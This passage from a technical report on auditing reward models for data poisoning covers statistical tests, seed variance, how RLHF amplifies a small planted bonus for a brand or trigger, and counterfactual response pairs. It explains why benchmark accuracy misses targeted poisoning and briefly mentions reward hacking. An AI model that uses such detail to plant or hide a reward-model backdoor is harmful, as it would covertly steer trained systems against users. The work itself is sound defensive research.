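which is 1.0% for p = 0.22 and 99.6% for p = 0.88.

In a benchmark of 2,200 comparisons, the same ten pairs would make up 0.45% of the total. A 66-point change in accuracy on them would move overall accuracy by 0.3 points, about a third of a standard error, which is too small to detect.

The ten-pair test depends on a large gap between the clean and poisoned rates. On the Reddit data, the clean model already favoured the target response 65% of the time and the poisoned models 90%, so an auditor would need roughly 55 pairs to do about as well. The auditor also has to know roughly what the clean rate is and suspect the right name. Someone who tests 100 names at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect about one false alarm, so testing many names requires a stricter cutoff.

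### Comparing item by item with a clean twin

The calculations so far compare two totals. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can do better by also training a clean twin, a reward model built the same way from the same data without the poison. They can then run both models on the same comparisons and look at where the two disagree.

Let L be the number of comparisons that the clean twin gets right and the suspect gets wrong, and G the number that go the other way. Comparisons that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not help to show which is more accurate. The drop in accuracy is (L − G)/n. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses

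$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}.$$

If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the test statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time.

Suppose the twin and the suspect disagree on 110 of 2,200 comparisons, with 66 losses and 44 gains. The drop is 1 point and χ² is 4.4, so the test detects it. If the two accuracies had come from separate test sets of 2,200 comparisons each, the standard error of the difference would have been about 1.3 points, and the same drop could not have been distinguished from noise. When the models disagree on 5% of items, detecting a 1-point drop with 80% power in a one-sided test takes about 3,100 comparisons. With separate test sets, it would take about 24,000 comparisons in each.

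The more closely the twin matches the suspect on ordinary content, the smaller the drop the test can detect. If the two agreed on everything except the target, every disagreement would be a loss. If losses and gains were equally likely, five disagreements would all be losses only once in 32 tries. With q at 0.1% and a 50-point fall in accuracy on the target, about 13,000 comparisons would then give 80% power, instead of 4.9 million. The test would still miss poisoning that depends on a secret trigger, because the two models wouldn't disagree on a benchmark that lacks the trigger.

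Two separately trained reward models rarely agree that well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final scoring layers on the same data, on top of the same frozen small language model, Gemma-2B. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4 in each section of the original RewardBench, so the scores typically differed from their average by about two points. Some of this variation is harmless, since shifting the scores of every response to a prompt equally doesn't change their ranking. But the result suggests that even reward models with the same base model and training data can disagree about individual responses.

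Such disagreements can cancel out in a total. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) followed language models through successive rounds of training on different preferences. In one case, with 1,000 held-out pairs about helpfulness, the average margin fell by only 0.013 after the second round, while the margin increased on 47.5% of the pairs. These models were policies trained directly on preferences, not reward models, but an average can hide opposing changes in both. Comparing results item by item reveals those changes, and paired permutation tests can also account for the size of the margins.

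A person who downloads a reward model has no clean twin to compare it with. Training one would take the original data with the poison removed, the training settings and the computing power, and anyone who could remove the poison would already have found it. Item-level results are public for 188 systems on 1,824 items of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, so an auditor can run McNemar's test against any of them, but these systems are a poor substitute for a twin because unpoisoned models also differ for many reasons. For example, two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same Skywork release, built on different base models, score 84.1 and 78.4 on that benchmark. A large χ² between two models is therefore not evidence that either was poisoned.

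### How much accuracy varies between training runs

Reward-model training starts from partly random weights and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed controls both, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. McNemar's test treats the two finished models as fixed, so it can correctly detect a difference between two clean runs that differ only in their seed.

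*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation by training 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the training on each task. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7 points on HH-RLHF helpfulness data and between 0.3 and 1.2 points across all the tasks. The largest models had 3 billion parameters.

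*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) repeated the measurement with an 8-billion-parameter model and RewardBench 2. The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five seeds. Across five runs with the same seed, it was 0.4, which the researchers attribute to small numerical differences in parallel computing. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but Malik and colleagues report gaps of similar size. Two of their reward models with the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of passes scored 72.9 and 71.9, and another such pair scored 60.0 and 59.1.

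Some of this variation would average out on a longer test, because runs that differ on scattered items will differ a little in their totals. The rest is a real difference in skill and would remain even if the auditor added more comparisons. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes this distinction for language models. Its 1,000-item benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation from training was roughly twice as large.

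Researchers can reduce seed noise by training many models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, establishing a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Reward models vary less. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the one-sided criterion used above, detecting a 1-point drop would take about 15 clean and 15 poisoned runs. This could help someone who suspects a dataset and can train on it repeatedly, but someone with a single suspect model has only one run to test. Even if that person knew the average score of clean runs exactly, the drop would have to be about 2.7 points for 80% power, or about 3.9 with only one clean twin.

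Developers often publish their best run, which can also hide a drop. If runs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, choosing the best of five raises the expected score by about 1.3 points, more than many of the losses in clean accuracy that poisoning studies report.

Seed variation also limits what those studies establish. The 7B models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned at random all scored higher than the clean one, but they were all compared with a single clean run, and if that run scored slightly low by chance, it would explain the whole pattern. Their results show that poisoning did not lower clean accuracy by several points, but they cannot rule out a drop of half a point.

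### RewardBench 2 at its real size

RewardBench 2's headline score weights its six domains equally, so the domains with few prompts contribute disproportionately to its standard error. The table gives standard errors at the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, alongside the variation between seeds reported in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. All figures except the number of prompts are in percentage points. The standard error for Ties is approximate because it treats a composite score as plain accuracy.

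| Domain | Prompts | Standard error | Standard deviation between seeds | Effect of one prompt on the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.035 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.104 |
| Math | 183 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.091 |
| Safety | 450 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.037 |
| Focus | 495 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.034 |
| Ties | 102 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 0.163 |
| Headline score | 1,865 | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

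The standard error of the headline score is 1.1 points, compared with about 0.7 if every prompt had equal weight. An auditor who knew the clean score exactly could therefore detect a drop of about 2.7 points with 80% power. That drop is larger than the 2-point gap between the top two models in Malik and colleagues' original table (84.1 and 82.1).

To lower the headline score by 2.7 points, poisoning would have to turn about 77 correct Factuality answers, or 80 correct Focus answers, into wrong ones. Poisoning that targeted a brand appearing in ten Factuality prompts could lower the score by at most 0.35 points. Safety is the domain most likely to contain an attacker's target, and reversing the model's preferences on every Safety prompt would lower the score by about 16 points. Reversing them on only a tenth of those prompts would lower it by 1.6 points, to 82.5.

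## Why test accuracy does not describe behaviour under optimization

A reward model can rank benchmark responses well and still rank a trained policy's responses badly. A benchmark's prompts and responses, which are fixed in advance, make up its audit distribution. During training, a policy generates its own responses, and over time it produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. The prompts and responses that arise once a developer has optimized a policy against the reward model make up the policy-induced distribution. A larger benchmark drawn from the same audit distribution reduces sampling error but would not reveal the reward model's errors on the policy's responses.

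### How training multiplies a rare response

Written out for a single prompt x, the training objective from the first section is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where the average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. To find the best possible policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

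where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the definition for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. Training all the way to π\* multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results.

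Suppose the starting policy mentions a certain brand in 0.1% of its responses to a prompt. A poisoned reward model gives those responses a bonus of b, and they otherwise score like the rest. If the original share is p, the share at the optimum is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{b/\beta}}.$$

With p = 0.001 and b = 5β, the multiplier is e⁵ ≈ 148 and the share rises to 12.9%.

| Bonus | Starting share 0.01% | Starting share 0.1% | Starting share 1% |
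|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 3β | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| 5β | 1.5% | 12.9% | 60.0% |
| 7β | 9.9% | 52.3% | 91.7% |
| 10β | 68.8% | 95.7% | 99.6% |

Accuracy on a benchmark that never mentions the brand does not depend on the size of the bonus. Drawing the benchmark's responses from the starting policy would hardly help, because if an auditor sampled two responses per prompt, exactly one would mention the brand in only 0.2% of pairs. After training, that share would rise to 22.5%. If accuracy falls by 50 points on such pairs, then by the sample-size formula from the previous section, the auditor would need about 1.2 million comparisons to detect the drop in overall accuracy before training and about 100 after it.

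A bonus of 5β can be small. With the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues set in their PPO experiments, it would be 0.25 points, which turns an even comparison into a 56% preference in the Bradley-Terry model. The KL penalty does little to stop the shift. Moving from 0.1% to 12.9% requires a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats, less than the 0.64 that the standard formula, log N − (N−1)/N, gives for choosing the best of four responses.

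Real training runs stop before the optimum, and many also rescale the rewards, so the table shows the direction in which optimization pushes the policy rather than the result of a given run. The policy also has to produce the target sometimes before it can be rewarded for it. At a starting share of 0.1%, it would do so about 100 times in 100,000 responses. If the starting policy gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero however large the bonus is.

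Best-of-N has a lower limit. Even if responses that mention the brand always win, choosing the best of 32 can raise their share only from 0.1% to 3.2%, the chance that at least one of the 32 mentions it. But Baumgärtner and colleagues fine-tuned on the winners and repeated the cycle three times. If the model mentioned the brand as often as the selected responses did after each round of fine-tuning, the share would rise from 3.2% to 64% and then to almost 100%.

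The reward model's average error is a poor predictor of these effects. A bonus of 5β on 0.1% of responses amounts to an average error of 0.005β. A bonus of 10β on 0.01% of responses has an average error one fifth as large, yet their share at the optimum is 69% instead of 13%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues) showed that a limit on a reward model's expected error cannot generally guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true quality between the trained policy and the best policy that training could have produced.

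### Order and size

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the optimal policy also depends on how much higher. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the example above, doubling the scores would raise the bonus from 5β to 10β and the brand's share from 13% to 96%. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about every measure that uses only the order of the scores.

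The size of the margins also affects how fast a policy learns. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across a policy's own responses to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this lower limit tenfold. Scores can be moved closer together without changing their order, so a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. A policy can also learn quickly from a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

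To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained others to imitate it. Some learned from responses written by the policy they would later train, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Others learned from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many different models. The researchers also compressed the ground truth's scores without changing their order.

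| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 63.0 | 66.0 | 0.630 |
| Trained half on each | 75.8 | 64.0 | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 76.2 | 58.7 | 0.314 |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |

An auditor who tested only on UltraFeedback would rate the third model 13 points above the first, although it is 7 points worse on the responses it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving. The compressed model had perfect accuracy but improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did.

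Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of models, because the artificially compressed one has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy is still desirable, since accurate models are usually less prone to reward hacking.

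One step in the proof is relevant to poisoning, although slow learning itself would not help a poisoner. In a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every response, a response that scores far enough above all the others becomes likely quickly, in a time inversely proportional to its starting probability. This step uses the reward model's scores, so it applies equally to a good answer and to an advertisement with a large bonus.

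### Four outcomes behind one set of scores

Lamparth and colleagues proved two theorems about what tests on a fixed distribution can establish. The theorems concern bias mitigation, not poisoning. In their setting, a developer finds that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, and edits the model to remove that preference. The researchers ask how a policy trained against the edited model will differ from one trained against the original.

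The paper classifies outcomes by whether true quality rises or falls and whether an irrelevant feature that the developer did not edit, such as a confident tone, shifts. A successful mitigation raises quality without shifting any such feature. A contaminated success raises quality but also shifts such a feature. Bias substitution shifts such a feature without raising quality, and overcorrection lowers quality without shifting any such feature.

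In the first result, Theorem 3.9, only the starting policy varies. β, the test, both versions of the reward model, the true reward and the list of features are fixed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that there are four starting policies for which every score computed on the test is the same, but training leads each to a different one of the four outcomes.

The proof reduces a response to three numbers: length y₁, confidence y₂ and quality y₃ (the names are illustrative). The true reward is y₃, the original reward model gives y₁ + y₂ + y₃, and the edited one gives y₂ + y₃. In the test, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed. They are also normally distributed in each starting policy, but there length may correlate with confidence or quality. When the reward is a sum of features, as it is here, training moves each feature's average in proportion to its covariance with the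 reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average quality by −ρ₁₃/β, where ρ₁₂ and ρ₁₃ are the correlations of length with confidence and quality.

| Outcome | ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −½ | 0 | +1/(2β) |
| Contaminated success | ½ | −½ | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) |
| Bias substitution | ½ | δ (small, positive) | −1/(2β) | −δ/β |
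| Overcorrection | 0 | ½ | 0 | −1/(2β) |

Any benchmark score depends only on the test responses' features, the rewards the two models assign them and, at most, their true quality. Changing the starting policy affects none of these, so ranking accuracy, calibration and the correlation between reward and length are the same in all four rows, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of every test response.

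The formal assumptions are mild. Rewards and features must be bounded on the starting policy's responses, so the proof cuts off the extremes of the normal distributions. No feature may duplicate a combination of the others in the test, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also assumes that the test responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. An auditor with enough responses from the starting policy could weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate how often the optimal policy would write it. But in practice, the sample might not include a rare target, and somebody would have to judge the quality of the responses.

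Theorem 3.10 shows that an auditor who also has the responses of the two optimized policies can identify the outcome from the change in true quality and in each irrelevant feature. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. What this method requires is more informative than the proof: samples from after optimization, a measure of true quality and a list of the features to watch.

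Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Pooled over all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. When they used the corrected models for best-of-N selection, the win rate on a chat benchmark fell for two models and rose for two others. On a mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. A developer could not have told from the correlation which models had become worse. In a separate training run, a penalty on length made a policy overconfident.

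### Whether the argument carries over to poisoning

Poisoning also changes a reward model's scores, so the formula for π\* applies unchanged. The impossibility result follows without a theorem when the benchmark lacks the poisoning target, because a clean and a poisoned reward model can then score every test response identically.

The effect of the bonus also depends on the starting policy. If a policy mentions the brand once in a million responses, a bonus of 5β raises the share of responses that mention it to only about 0.015%. For the policy in the earlier example, the same bonus raises it to 13%. The poisoned reward model has the same benchmark accuracy in both cases, so an auditor could not use that accuracy to predict how much harm to expect.

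But whether a reward model is poisoned is a different question from how much harm it will do. The outcomes in Theorem 3.9 depend on both the reward model and the policy, whereas a bonus for a brand is a property of the reward model alone. An auditor who knows the brand can therefore measure the bonus by scoring suitable pairs, without training anything, which is why the ten-pair test described earlier works. The theorem rules out certain conclusions from a fixed test, but an auditor can still write a better test.

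The remedy in Theorem 3.10 is less useful against poisoning. It requires a list of features to watch, and an auditor who doesn't know the target can't list it. Optimization could make mentions of a brand 100 times more common, but someone would still have to notice them. For a trigger in the prompt, optimization may not help the auditor at all. The policy generates only responses, so a trigger missing from the training prompts stays missing throughout the run. Rando and Tramèr's policies learned the trigger behaviour while training on prompts that included the trigger.

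### How well benchmark scores predict results

Leaderboards still have some use. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual questions and other skills. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices.

Accuracy works well for Best-of-N because the method uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Best-of-N also chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes, so its selections resemble ordinary responses more than a heavily optimized policy's responses might.

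The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine general tasks. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on those tasks. Some of the reward models came from the same family as the policy, and others came from a different chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They deliberately trained three of the reward models on data with flipped preferences.

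| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Flipped preferences, first model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Flipped preferences, second model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Flipped preferences, third model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Two from the policy's family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
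| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. Among the nine models in the first row, benchmark scores spanned 19 points while PPO results spanned only 1.2, and the best policy came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The individual results give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result across all 17 reward models. Leaving out the single worst model reduces it to 0.21, so the benchmark could identify a terrible reward model but not the best of the decent ones.

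The models trained on flipped preferences are examples of wholesale corruption. The second model learned almost nothing useful and scored close to chance, and its policy's score did not change. The third ranked responses largely in reverse, and its policy lost 16 points. Both models' accuracy was so low that nobody would choose them from a leaderboard. These experiments did not test targeted poisoning, and PPO results like these would not necessarily reveal it. They are averages over general tasks, and a policy that advertised a soft drink in 13% of its replies could still solve mathematics problems.

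Accuracy should detect random label noise more easily than targeted poisoning, because random noise damages a reward model across all topics. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped at random. They treated each in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. They compared each copy's accuracy with how much of the achievable improvement a policy gained when optimized against it. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

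Testing a reward model on the kind of prompts it would be used on helped only sometimes. For best-of-N, the correlation between accuracy and results was 0.72 on code and 0.61 on mathematics. Under PPO, the correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all update the same policy.

One of their results seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about targeted poisoning. Testing the reward models on responses from the policy they would later be used to optimize did not consistently improve the predictions. The correlation was lower than on the original benchmark with best-of-N (0.64 against 0.75) and slightly higher with PPO (0.65 against 0.61). These responses came from the policy before training, so they did not include whatever optimization would make common. Random flips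 also do not create a single overrated feature that a policy could learn to exploit.

A benchmark built around the relevant attribute might predict better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of generally high-quality responses, only one of which meets a particular user's requirements. It predicted the ranking of six reward models better than two existing personalized benchmarks did, for both best-of-N and PPO. But the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37, and a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. This is weak support for the paper's claim that accuracy on the benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy.

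Changing how a benchmark combines its results may also help. The survey *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's failures, predicted the performance of trained policies better than averages did. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a few greatly overrated responses can outweigh thousands of correct rankings. But pessimistic evaluation helps only if the tested responses include the failures.

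## Counterfactual response pairs

An auditor who suspects a particular target can write the responses that a benchmark lacks. A counterfactual pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute, such as praise for a brand. The difference between their scores estimates how much that attribute adds. The method requires no access to the reward model beyond its scores, but the auditor has to write the pairs carefully and know how an unpoisoned model would score them.

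### Making and scoring the pairs

The auditor starts with ordinary prompts and responses and asks a language model to rewrite each response so that the attribute appears or disappears and nothing else changes. The reward model then scores both versions. If y⁺ is the version with the attribute and y⁻ the version without it, two summaries over n pairs are

$$\text{mean margin}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big],\qquad \text{win rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)>r(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

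The win rate and the mean margin can lead to opposite conclusions. If the attribute raises the score by 0.1 points in 90 pairs and lowers it by 2 points in the other 10, the win rate is 90% but the mean margin is −0.11. The win rate has no units, so the auditor can compare it across reward models. The mean margin measures the size of the effect, which matters once a policy trains on the scores.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why the easier method of comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute in an existing dataset doesn't isolate the attribute's effect. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison measures the effect of typos along with that of sentiment. The difference in averages can then be large even if the attribute doesn't affect the reward model's score.

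Rewriting a response keeps its topic and most of its wording fixed if the edits are small. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) keep them small by prompting a language model first to pick out the words relevant to the attribute, then to change the response around those words. In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" lowers the response's score below its rival's. Making the same advice vaguer also lowers its score, but not enough to change the ranking, so an auditor who recorded only changed rankings would miss this effect.

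Testing an attribute in both directions gives stronger evidence than testing it in one, because an edit that moved scores at random would pass a single test about half the time. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an attribute to the lower-scoring of two responses, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. GPT-4o proposed attributes that might explain the scores of three reward models. Adding the attribute raised the score for 46% to 50% of the proposals and removing it lowered the score for 44% to 47%, but only 35% to 38% passed both tests.

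### Why the auditor should rewrite twice

Language models tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attribute that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. It corrected the typos too. One review received these scores:

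| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct answer of zero. The method therefore discards the original. For a response that has the attribute, it computes

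$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where Re(y, 0) is the response rewritten to lack the attribute and Re(·, 1) restores it. For a response that lacks the attribute, the method first adds it and then removes it.

This works when the score is the sum of two parts that do not interact, and the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit. One part, f(w), depends on the attribute w and on features no rewrite touches. The other part, g, depends on features the rewriter may change, such as spelling. Comparing an original that has the attribute with its first rewrite gives f(1) − f(0) plus the difference in g between the author's style and the rewriter's. When both versions come from the rewriter, g has the same average on each side and cancels. Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions.

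As the share of misspelled words increased, the estimates from single rewrites and from the plain comparison of averages drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it. On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did, so part of the well-known preference for long answers may come from how people measured it. Rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for both rounds on 25,000 film reviews.

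Both conditions are hard to meet when the attribute is a brand mention. Adding a mention lengthens a response and removing one shortens it, so length changes with the attribute however many times the auditor rewrites. The reward bonus for the brand may also depend on style. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model, PaLM 2, to write all their poisoned replies, so their reward models could have learned to favour the brand mainly in text that sounds like PaLM 2. Double rewriting would then measure the bonus in the auditor's rewriting style, and it could be larger or smaller in a policy's own style.

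### What ordinary reward models prefer

Counterfactual pairs also reveal strong preferences in reward models with no known poisoning. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs for five features common in language models' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature and tested four reward models trained on Skywork's public preference data and three general language models acting as judges. Three people compared the responses in each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

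The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs and padded answers in 60.1%. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. For the reward models, it averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

A feature can score high on one measure and low on the other. Lists had a very high skew rate but the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. With flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did but disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs, which an auditor who only compared the two rates would have missed.

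Clean data can produce a high skew rate, so a win rate of 90% does not show that anyone tampered with the data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, when only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to prefer lists almost every time from such a tendency if lists are an easy feature to learn. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the reward model's choice averaged +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices on the same pairs.

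### A brand mention, worked through

Take the question about boiling an egg and an invented brand, Larkfield. The auditor has a language model add a sentence praising Larkfield eggs to the answer, remove it again, replace the praise with criticism, and give the same praise to a rival brand. Suppose a clean reference model and a suspect model return these scores:

| Version of the answer | Clean reference model | Suspect model |
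|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Praise for Larkfield added | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Praise removed again | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Criticism of Larkfield | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Same praise for a rival | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The third row is the right baseline because it shares the rewriter's style but doesn't mention the brand. Relative to it, praise for Larkfield lowers the score by 0.6 points in the clean model, as an irrelevant advertisement should, but raises it by 0.9 in the suspect model. Criticism of Larkfield lowers the score in both models, so the suspect model does not simply reward the name. Praise for the rival lowers the score by 0.6 points in one model and 0.5 in the other, so the suspect model does not reward advertisements in general.

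Subtracting the rival's score from Larkfield's gives 0 for the clean model and 1.4 for the suspect model. This removes most of the effect of length, because the two versions differ by only about a word. Both scores come from the same model, so the comparison needs no clean reference model when the brand is invented. With real brands, a difference is weaker evidence of poisoning, because a reward model may have learned from ordinary text to score praise for a respected charity above praise for a tobacco company.

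Experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues show why the auditor should test praise and criticism separately. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which a reply mentioning the name outscored the reply people had preferred. The figures for the sentiment the attacker did not want are 100% minus the published rates.

| Reward model | Praise wins, HH-RLHF | Criticism wins, HH-RLHF | Praise wins, SHP | Criticism wins, SHP |
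|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.5 | 13.9 | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| Poisoned to favour praise | 95.2 | 18.0 | 91.2 | 39.2 |
| Poisoned to favour criticism | 24.6 | 80.4 | 18.9 | 88.5 |

On HH-RLHF, poisoning to favor praise raised the win rate of praise by 65 points and barely affected that of criticism. On SHP, the Reddit data, it raised the win rate of praise by 29 points and lowered that of criticism by 28. An auditor who tested mentions of the name on SHP with equal amounts of praise and criticism would have missed the attack, because the overall win rate would have been about 65% for both the clean and the poisoned models.

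### Where the baseline comes from

A raw win rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the clean models already preferred the target version in 22% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 65% on SHP. The rewriting problem probably explains much of that gap, since the researchers compared PaLM 2's replies with the originals and did not rewrite twice. On SHP, the clean model scored both praise and criticism above the Reddit originals, which suggests it was rewarding polished writing. On HH-RLHF, a language model had also written the originals.

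Averages can hide a clean model's bias toward praise or criticism. The clean HH-RLHF model preferred praise to criticism of the same name in 64.4% of pairs, but on average it chose the target sentiment 49.7% of the time. That average has to be near 50% because it counts every pair twice, once with praise as the target and once with criticism.

A clean reference model can supply a baseline if it scores the same pairs. It should preferably share the suspect's base model, because some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it was built on (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). If the auditor cannot find a close match, several different references are better than one. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a reward model with a bias toward the keyword "AI". For 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not seen in training, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two responses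 with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model scored the keyword version higher 76.9% of the time and gave it an average of 5.84 points, compared with 5.23 for the other version. Four outside reward models gave the keyword version lower average scores and more often preferred the version without it. The disagreement with all four is better evidence of a defect than the 76.9% alone.

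People can also provide the baseline. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment for four of their five features, so three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost about $300. For a brand mention, people would mostly decide whether an unrequested advertisement improves an answer. With only three votes per pair, each majority is noisy, so the auditor should rely more on the overall rate than on any single pair.

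A language model can judge far more pairs than people can, but it has its own biases. The judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An auditor who used those judges as the standard would have concluded that the reward models were not flattering enough. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an auditor should compare a judge's choices with people's on the attribute being tested before trusting it.

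### Edits that should change nothing

Some rewrites preserve the meaning of a response or the ranking of a pair, so the reward model's ranking should stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such transformations to the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. It compares rankings instead of raw scores because an edit may justifiably lower a response's score. For example, ten quotation marks around an answer make it uglier, but if both answers get them, the better one should still rank higher.

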